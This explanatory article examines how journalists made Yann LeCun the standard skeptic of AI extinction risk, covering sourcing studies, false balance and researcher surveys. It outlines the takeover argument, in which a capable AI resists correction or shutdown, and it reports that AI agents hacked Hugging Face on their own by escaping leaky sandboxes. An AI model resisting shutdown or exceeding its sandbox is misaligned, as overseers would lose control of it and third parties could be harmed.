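# Yann LeCun as the press's designated skeptic of AI extinction risk

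## Who Yann LeCun is and what the extinction dispute is about

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's artificial intelligence. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could kill everyone, but LeCun thinks it won't. Since 2023, he has been the scientist reporters most readily quote for that view.

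A New York Times story from 30 May 2023 illustrates LeCun's role as the press's designated skeptic of AI extinction risk. That day the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) listed among the signers the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, two of the three Turing Award winners often called the godfathers of modern AI. He added in brackets that LeCun, the third winner, "had not signed as of Tuesday".

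Plenty of other prominent researchers hadn't signed either, and Roose didn't list them. LeCun's missing signature was worth mentioning because the two researchers who shared the prize with him had signed. But Roose didn't say why LeCun hadn't, and people may not sign because they disagree, dislike the wording, or haven't got round to it. Further down, Roose reported that some skeptics think the technology is too immature to pose an existential threat. That is roughly half of LeCun's view, though Roose didn't attribute it to him.

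### The work and the posts

LeCun's reputation rests on the convolutional neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts them over many examples until the network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photo, into the right output, such as the label "cat". ACM (2019), the Association for Computing Machinery, gave this account when it announced the prize. "Deep learning" means training a neural network that has many layers.

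Hinton explained what the layers do in a podcast interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). A unit might have strong positive weights on a column of three pixels and strong negative weights on another column just to the right. If both columns are equally bright, the contributions cancel and the unit stays inactive. If the left is bright and the right is dark, the unit fires, indicating a small piece of vertical edge. A unit in the next layer can detect edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak, and with enough layers the network can recognize a bird. A network is convolutional if it uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it only has to learn to detect an edge once, however large the picture.

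In the late 1980s, at the University of Toronto and then at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, LeCun was the first person to train a network like this on images of handwritten digits. From the mid-1990s, the manufacturer NCR put his system into cheque-reading machines for banks. At one point it processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025).

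His main posts:

- 1988: joined Bell Labs, after a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto.
- 2003 to the present: professor at New York University (part-time while at Facebook).
- December 2013 to January 2018: founding director of FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory.
- January 2018 to the end of 2025: chief AI scientist at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.
- Since the end of 2025: founder and chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to predict how a situation will change.

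Journalists have often missed that LeCun stopped running Facebook's AI lab in January 2018. SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) reported that he was handing the lab over to Jérôme Pesenti, formerly of IBM. Fourteen months later, BGR's *The 'godfathers of AI' just won this year's Turing Award* (2019) still called him Facebook's director of AI research, as did Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the organization that gives the award. Roose wrote in 2023 that he "leads Meta's A.I. research efforts". *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), given to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, described his role more exactly as chief AI scientist, working on research, development strategy and "scientific leadership". The error is small, but it presents a senior scientist as the executive in charge.

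### How three people became the godfathers

People often call ACM's Turing Award the Nobel Prize of computing, and it comes with $1 million from Google. In March 2019, ACM announced that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had won the 2018 award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. According to ACM, they belonged to a small group who were still committed to neural networks in the early 2000s, and other AI researchers were at first skeptical of their efforts. LeCun had been Hinton's postdoc and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. He and Bengio were also running a research programme that Hinton had founded at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

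"Godfather" seems to have belonged to Hinton alone at first. Before the Turing Award, the University of Toronto relayed his remark to the Daily Telegraph: "I feel slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather". ACM then headed its press release "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", and Bloomberg's *Three 'Godfathers of Deep Learning' Selected for Turing Award* extended Hinton's title to all three winners. On the day of the announcement, BGR called them the godfathers of AI as a whole. Within a week, Vanian (2019) treated the name as established, writing in Fortune's *Eye on A.I* that the trio were "otherwise known as" the godfathers of deep learning.

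This matters for the extinction story because the press can present the three godfathers as split two to one. Forlini (2026) still opened *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* with that split more than three years after the Times ran its bracketed remark, writing that only LeCun, of the three, is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

### The argument he rejects

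The case for extinction risk comes in many versions, but the skeleton is short.

Companies are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at most kinds of thinking, including planning, persuasion and writing software. The extinction dispute is about what could happen if they one day succeed.

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals in code. A system can score well in training while pursuing a goal slightly different from the one they intended.

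Normally people would notice the mismatch and fix it. But a system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. So a capable enough system has a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and it may succeed if it plans better than they do. After that, people survive only if its goals happen to be compatible with their survival.

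Hinton said of AI at the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over". In another University of Toronto interview, he allowed that people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, then added, "But maybe not." The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who works on the same problem, asked how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

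The word "eventually" matters because the argument doesn't depend on a date. Some people who make it do give one. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, an Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance above 10% within ten years. But someone could dismiss that estimate and still accept every step of the argument. Many stories also use "existential risk" as a synonym for extinction, though the term includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

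### Language models and open weights

Two technologies come up in nearly every story about this dispute. One is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train it mainly to predict the next piece of text. Over an enormous quantity of writing, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and developers slightly adjust its weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually did. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes it more helpful and gets it to refuse dangerous requests.

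Roose tied the alarm of 2023 to recent progress in language models, and the three prizewinners disagree about how far these models can go. Hinton told Stewart that a language model understands a question "in pretty much the same way people do", while LeCun thinks such models lack most of what understanding requires.

The other piece of technology is open weights. A finished model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Reporters usually call the second option "open source". Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came to agree with LeCun about openness, according to GZERO Media. That September, LeCun argued to the Senate for the free exchange of "open source code, and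 trained models", as quoted in NYU Courant's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. Openness matters to the extinction dispute because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copies, and those strangers can train it to stop refusing requests. That is alarming to someone who accepts the argument about lost control, but someone who rejects it has only ordinary misuse to worry about.

### Two claims that sound like one

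LeCun responds that today's methods, and language models in particular, will not soon produce AI with human-level abilities. He also claims that when such AI does come, people can build it to be safe.

He made the claim about timing to TIME magazine in January 2024. In a passage that the site OODA Loop reprinted, he said that AI systems, unlike intelligent beings, don't understand the physical world, can't plan a series of actions towards a goal, and can't reason for a long time. He added that humans and animals have a working memory, and "LLMs don't have that."

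LeCun has been trying to build human-level AI and does not say that it is impossible. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that in the title of his October 2024 lecture at Columbia University, he asked how machines could reach human-level intelligence and "yet are steerable and safe". He may also have shortened his forecast at some point. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three", to revise their estimates of when machines would match people, which had been decades or even centuries. Bengio was speaking for LeCun, so the claim deserves some caution.

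While LeCun was still at Meta, Lex Fridman introduced him on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* as believing that human-level AI will arrive one day and "will not escape human control". In Forlini's interview, LeCun applied the same thinking to existing systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, and he called such incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done what their developers asked, and the sandboxes (sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". Someone who disagrees with LeCun about extinction risk could accept all of this and be more worried by it, because developers may fail to build safe systems even if it is possible to do so. LeCun complained in the same interview that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

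Either claim could be true without the other. If LeCun is right about time but wrong about control, human-level AI is decades away and nobody will be able to control it when it comes. Hinton and Bengio would have been early, which is a much smaller mistake than being wrong, and Russell's question would still stand. If instead a language model reached human level next year and turned out to be manageable, LeCun would have lost the scientific argument he has spent years on, but he would still have been right that AI wouldn't kill everyone.

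Other skeptics don't necessarily hold both. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to a television interview about human extinction. The full headline of his article, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), includes the deadline "by 2030", so someone could agree with it without having a view about later decades. Marcus also wrote that AI poses many real risks.

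News stories tend to run the two claims together, partly because LeCun does. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports his reasons in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, and they are of different kinds. He said today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know, though those were two large exceptions by late 2026. This argument is about timing, so it stops being reassuring once the systems improve. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, a claim about control that, if true, would remain reassuring as the systems improve. Readers can tell which kind of reassurance a quotation offers by asking whether it would still help if human-level AI arrived next year.

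LeCun's claim about control does depend partly on his claim about time. Much of his confidence about control comes from a design of his own, "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only by searching for actions that meet set objectives within set limits. Language models don't work like that. If he is wrong about time and they reach human level first, the safety case for his design won't apply to them. He would need a separate argument, and in Seoul he offered only a brief one, that developers can fine-tune a language model not to give dangerous answers.

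## How reporters came to choose LeCun as the dissenting voice

When famous scientists warn that AI could kill everyone, a reporter covering the warning usually wants a quote from someone who disagrees. Thousands of AI researchers could provide one, but the reporter has only a few hours, and calling someone new is risky because they may not call back or may talk at length without saying anything quotable.

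In interviews for the Reuters Institute's December 2019 factsheet *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, British technology journalists described how they choose sources. One said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you stick with them, perhaps for too long. Some had traffic targets to meet. Journalists also looked to other outlets for topics and sources, and some admitted taking quotes from published articles and rewriting the text around them. A researcher who appears in one story therefore tends to appear in several more, sometimes without giving another interview.

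LeCun is a convenient dissenter for reporters. He is blunt, and he posts his opinions publicly, so they can quote him without an interview. They can also explain briefly why his view matters, because he shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both worried about extinction risk.

### What studies of news sources can show about one man

The Reuters Institute researchers studied which AI academics get into the news. They searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a specialty, and selected the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. Then they counted how often each name appeared alongside AI keywords in 34 major UK outlets and 80 major US ones from September 1980 to September 2019.

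| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned scholars: share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70% |
| The same ten: share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited scholars: share of news mentions | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| The same ten: share of academic citations | 27.4% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with industry ties, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |
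| Scholars with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |

Reporters in each country kept going back to about ten people, most of whom were not among the ten that other researchers cited most. Across both countries, the 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the press mentions but only 18.3% of the citations.

The researchers also fitted a negative binomial regression, a model suited to counts where most people score near zero and a few score very high. It estimates how each trait relates to mentions when the others are held equal. Industry ties were the strongest predictor, associated with about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, though the uncertainty was large. Citations didn't predict mentions, but everyone in the sample was already among the 150 most cited in their country, so reporters may well look for eminent scientists without considering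 how eminent they are.

An association like this doesn't show what causes it. Company press offices pitch their scientists to reporters, and one journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already well known. Both could be true of LeCun, who was a leading researcher when Facebook hired him and then spent twelve years with the support of a large company's press office.

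LeCun, with a professorship and a technology company's salary, fits the factsheet's description of the much-quoted academic, though its text doesn't single him out. Its count ended more than three years before extinction became a regular news story, so reporters already favoured people like him by then. That doesn't explain why any particular reporter chose him.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the remaining 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. She found that the Times typically presented experts from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, regardless of what they claimed. She doesn't say how many articles she read, so it is hard to know how much the percentages would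 change over another three months. She doesn't mention LeCun, but as a Meta employee he would have counted as an insider while playing the skeptic, a role the Times usually gave to outsiders. This unusual combination is probably useful to a reporter who wants a skeptic nobody can dismiss as ignorant of the technology.

The most careful of these studies, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), is also the least relevant to LeCun. For the study, three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with such a stake. The choice of source is therefore associated with the tone of stories about products, but those stories are quite different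 from coverage of a scientist's views on extinction risk. The articles also date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, and only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. They can't show how LeCun got his role, because it hardly existed then.

### Spring 2023

It existed within a year. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. The later articles relied more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. (Ryazanov and colleagues also cite the Reuters Institute's 70% figure, but they attach it to the ten most cited scholars. It belongs to the ten most mentioned. In the US, the ten most cited got 3.6%.)

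In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not and tweeted that he disagreed with its premise. About three weeks after GPT-4 came out, he and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued against the pause at an online event that VentureBeat covered. They accepted that AI needed some regulation, but not at the expense of research.

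Then Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak about the dangers of AI. One of the three "godfathers of AI" was now warning about it, but reporters hadn't yet worked out where the other two, LeCun and Bengio, stood. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* set both against Hinton and described Bengio's view as "more neutral". In the same week, O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported for the Associated Press that Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though Bengio added that, of the two, he was "more on the optimistic side".

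In the first week of May, one of the world's largest news agencies ran O'Brien's story about scientists disagreeing over AI's dangers. The story mentioned LeCun only as the third prizewinner, who worked at Facebook's parent company, and didn't give his opinion. The dissenter was Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Gomez called talk of an extinction-level event "not a productive discourse to have".

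The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, issued on 30 May 2023, named "Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio" in its opening sentence. The organizers were using the prize to show that serious people were worried, which gave reporters a reason to ask what the third winner, LeCun, thought. Kevin Roose of The New York Times noted in parentheses that LeCun had not signed. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* described all three men as godfathers of AI and reported that LeCun found "these apocalyptic warnings" overblown.

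The BBC relied on a tweet in which LeCun wrote that most AI researchers face-palm at such prophecies. Silicon UK reproduced the tweet with its date, 4 May, nearly four weeks before the statement came out. LeCun almost certainly hadn't changed his mind, but BBC readers could easily have mistaken the old remark for a reply to the statement.

This portrayal of LeCun then spread from outlet to outlet, much as the British journalists had described. On 5 June, IT Brew (2023) repeated that he hadn't signed, crediting the New York Times but dropping Roose's "as of Tuesday". By 15 June, Fortune (2023) was describing the fears of two AI godfathers and then adding, "LeCun, however, is more optimistic". He had just spoken at a press event in Paris. In July, ABC News quoted a remark he had made to MIT Technology Review. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*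 (2023) reproduces the ABC passage.

### What LeCun did to get the part

LeCun also made it easy for reporters to cast him as the dissenter. "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style," he said in TIME's 2023 profile *Yann LeCun*. When the interviewer asked why he differed so drastically from "the other godfathers of deep learning", he didn't object to the comparison. He said that Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did and had "all of a sudden" begun to worry. Earlier in the interview, before he was asked about them, he had named Hinton and Bengio as researchers who "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe".

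In October 2023 he tried to recruit some company. In a Facebook post, he called on what he said was a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant people who don't believe in extinction scenarios, or who think humans have the power to make AI safe and that open-source platforms are the best way to do it. (Only surveys of researchers could show whether they are a majority.)

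Bengio replied underneath that the issue was prudence, and that nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe alongside powerful AI systems whose goals didn't match theirs. He agreed that humans have a say in how AI turns out, but estimated that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in its safety and governance. He had supported open source all his adult life, but thought releasing much more powerful systems would be like handing out dangerous weapons.

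According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that researchers should design AI for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, and that a good deal of money was already going into safe and reliable systems. He rejected the weapons analogy, saying AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, sided with Bengio on the analogy. The thread drew more than 150 comments.

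The argument was substantial, but the press presented it as a quarrel between the "godfathers" of AI. *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*, a newsletter item in The Peak, gave each of the two positions about a paragraph. It also included Hinton, the third godfather, and placed him on "Team AI Might Kill Us All".

At the end of the month Ng accused big technology companies of lying about AI risk to shut out competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Business Insider reported that LeCun then told Hinton on X that he and Bengio were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to ban open research. VentureBeat covered the posts as a dispute with Hinton and Bengio on one side and Ng and LeCun on the other, and called all four godfathers. But LeCun pointed out that he hadn't used the word "lying", and said he thought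 some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong.

LeCun and Bengio also disagreed less than the coverage implied. Bengio told Business Insider that LeCun had agreed human-level AI was plausible within "a few years to a few decades", a range Bengio also accepted. They differed on how to act when the uncertainty is that wide and, in Bengio's words, "the stakes are too high".

Reporters also quote Ng, but he never became the standard dissenter, even though he opposed the pause at the same event as LeCun, attacked the extinction warnings that autumn in stronger terms, and had helped found one of the best-known AI laboratories. Unlike LeCun, he hadn't won the Turing Award, and VentureBeat's attempt to count him as a godfather didn't catch on. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that LeCun owes his role more to the prize than to his opinions or his willingness to post them.

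### From third godfather to "best-credentialed skeptic"

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal called LeCun the "best-credentialed skeptic". The phrase reflects why reporters call him, since it refers to his credentials and not to any argument he has made. The designer Josh Clark summarized the Journal's profile on 14 October, in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (2024), and named Christopher Mims as its author. Within about a week, TechSpot ran its own story about the interview, focused on LeCun's rude dismissal of the threat.

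A later Journal profile, tied to LeCun's plans for a startup, annoyed Gary Marcus, who objected that the headline presented LeCun as a lone genius when others had criticized language models well before him. Marcus listed his own articles from 2019 and 2020 and a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, and said that LeCun had been hostile to his criticisms at the time. Marcus wants credit for himself, which could bias his account, but he is right that LeCun wasn't a lone voice, since other people had published the same view years earlier. However, his complaint concerns the limits of language models, and being first to point those out wouldn't make anyone an authority on extinction.

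By 2026 reporters were also turning to LeCun to dispute other kinds of alarm about AI. In May, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) used the same "godfather" label to introduce his views on employment, although his Turing Award does not make him an authority on the labour market.

By October, when Forlini called him the only one of the three who wasn't deeply concerned, LeCun had left Meta but was still the press's dissenting voice. Her article noted that someone outside the trio, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face hack, much as LeCun did. A day later, Constantin (2026) retold the Fortune interview for The Next Web in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Ten days after that, LeCun was in Seoul, where Park contrasted him with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose worries about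 losing control of AI had prompted talk of slowing down.

### Who objects to the choice

People who take extinction risk seriously tend to think reporters rely on LeCun too much. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose it was a common misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". Quoting the same famous doubter in every story could feed that impression. The physicist Max Tegmark was more annoyed by the quality of LeCun's comments. In a post of 29 October 2023 that DailyAI reprinted, he said that nobody could refute the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others "with snark and corporate lobbying alone", and asked LeCun for arguments.

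LeCun does have arguments. Tegmark had debated him on stage that June, with Bengio on Tegmark's side and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on LeCun's. In the TIME interview, LeCun compared AI to the jet airliner, which took decades of careful engineering to become safe, and outlined his objective-driven design. TIME's editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Letting him make his argument and then supplying a fact that tests it is a good way to handle him. A story about whether AI will kill everyone would also be worse if it quoted nobody who doubts it. The complaint is fair when reporters use only his put-downs, but it isn't a reason to stop interviewing him.

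Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm who studies coverage of technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that doom has crowded out everything else because it attracts readers. In mid-2023 a Guardian writer reported that the paper's piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on best cases. Weiss-Blatt also says that reporters quote warnings without mentioning the movements behind them, mainly effective altruism and the rationalist community, or the billionaires who fund those movements. She doesn't discuss LeCun, but if she is right, quoting one well-known skeptic does little to balance the coverage.

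The best answer to Weiss-Blatt's account comes from Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he cites research that found AI coverage mostly positive and led by industry. In the UK in 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations". Most of that work predates ChatGPT, though, and Nielsen concedes that early research on British headlines about generative AI came closer to Weiss-Blatt's account. Ryazanov and colleagues also found more talk of danger after ChatGPT's launch. Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt are probably both right about different parts of the news, since product launches go to the business pages while extinction warnings get their own headlines.

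LeCun doesn't lack press coverage, at least compared with the other two prizewinners. In November 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) focused on Hinton alone, and CBS News gave Bengio a story of his own. Fortune had run two such stories about LeCun that year. Weiss-Blatt's request that reporters say who pays for a warning is a good one, and it applies equally to reassurance from someone on Meta's payroll.

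Researchers who study AI's present harms object that an argument among three men about the future leaves out what AI is doing to people now. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he hadn't spoken out while he was at Google, particularly after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Quoting LeCun doesn't address this objection, because his disagreement with those who fear extinction is still about extinction. The sourcing studies suggest the problem is general. Women made up 6% of the Reuters Institute's sample, and only 8 of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded cited an activist.

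Hendrycks also replied to this objection, telling the BBC that people shouldn't set present and future risks against each other, since dealing with some of today's problems could help with later ones. Bengio had warned about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs for years before he turned to extinction. Some reporters also included other people. On 30 May 2023, the BBC gave LeCun one sentence and gave several to Elizabeth Renieris, an Oxford researcher who was worried about unfair automated decisions and misinformation. The objection is strongest against short pieces like The Peak's, which cover only the disagreement between the godfathers and quote nobody else.

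## Judging how much weight one dissenting scientist should get

When a story about extinction risk gives Hinton's warning and LeCun's dissent the same space, readers may conclude that AI researchers are evenly split. If researchers aren't evenly split, the story is an example of false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favours one of them.

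The term became a standard criticism of journalism largely because of climate reporting. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were contributing to the warming and that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Climate scientists by then largely agreed that people were contributing, so reporters who followed the ordinary rule of hearing both sides misled their readers about the science.

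That criticism fits AI extinction less well. Climate scientists were explaining a change that had already begun and could check their explanations against temperature records. LeCun and Hinton are forecasting the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet. Nobody has measured a consensus on that forecast, and opinion doesn't divide neatly into two camps. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance agrees with LeCun that it probably won't happen and with Hinton that it is likely enough to worry about, so a reporter could quote that person on either side.

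Reporters can still mislead readers about how common each view is. The headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) set a poll of chief executives against one "A.I. godfather", LeCun. Readers learn from it what many executives and one scientist think, but nothing about the views of scientists in general.

### Two out of three godfathers

Many stories cite the two-to-one split among the godfathers of AI. Three people are a tiny sample of AI researchers, and ACM gave them the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which has little to do with forecasting. They had also worked together, so they didn't form their views in isolation.

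Even three researchers picked at random would tell readers little about whether the field is mostly alarmed or mostly calm. If half of all AI researchers were worried about extinction, a random three would include exactly two worried ones about 38% of the time. The figure would be about 24% if 90% were worried, and about 19% if only 30% were.

The split does show that people who know the technology extremely well can disagree widely about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, lists personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. The people on the list don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

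### What researchers answer when somebody asks them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest recent survey. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 who wrote something named existential risk. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype".

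They are a weaker corrective than that, because the question was about priorities. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers. Another 4% concerned aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, which the team counted separately. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. So a reporter can't use the 3.4% to work out how many researchers consider extinction unlikely.

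For probabilities, the best broad source is an older survey. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The results came out in January 2024, and a journal published them in October 2025. Respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got:

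- less than 5% from 42% of respondents
- at least 5% but less than 10% from 20% of them
- 10% or more from 38% of them.

The median estimate was 5%. Seniority made little difference to the answers, which is one reason not to give a prizewinner's estimate much extra weight.

These numbers are imprecise. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 47% gave at least 10%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Random variation between the two groups of respondents may explain the gap, but nobody should treat a difference of a few percentage points as meaningful.

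Skeptics have a more serious complaint about who answered the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers Grace's team invited. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the response rate at 15% and suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't bothered to open the survey.

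Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within each group, those who responded may still have had different attitudes from those who didn't. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the team asks about the same topic in several ways and reports when the wording matters. This addresses Dietterich's complaint about framing more than it addresses the concern that skeptics were less likely to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues, who also criticize the framing, had an even lower response rate and concede that their respondents probably selected themselves.

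The 2023 survey is also old, and opinion about AI can change quickly. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. A reporter therefore can't assume that researchers have become more frightened just because AI has improved.

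There are some signs that AI researchers have become more worried about extinction. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers Grace's team surveyed preferred slower progress. But these were different surveys, and people can want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, described interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Twenty-five people can't represent the whole field, but they are a better guide to it than three would be.

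### Is he in the majority?

In his "face-palming" post of May 2023, LeCun claimed that most AI researchers dismiss prophecies of doom. Grace's survey partly supports him. Of 671 respondents asked how much people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

But 58% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so many of them must think both that the public is confused and that the danger is real. More than half also rated Stuart Russell's central worry, that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as a very important problem or one of the field's most important. LeCun was right that popular fears often exasperate researchers, but he was probably wrong that most researchers think there is nothing to fear, unless those who ignored the survey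 are very different from those who answered it.

Among respondents, 42% put the chance of the worst outcome below 5%, so some of LeCun's critics are wrong to say he is almost alone. Not all of that 42% go as low as he does. At most 36% of all respondents can have put the chance at zero, because 64% gave some chance to both the best and the worst outcomes.

Whether LeCun or Hinton is further from the typical researcher depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. LeCun is about 5 percentage points below the median of 5%, and Hinton is 5 to 15 points above it, so LeCun is at least as close in points. As a ratio, Hinton's estimate is two to four times the median, while LeCun's is at least 500 times smaller than it. The ratio is the better guide to how much to spend on preventing a disaster, and by that measure LeCun is the outlier.

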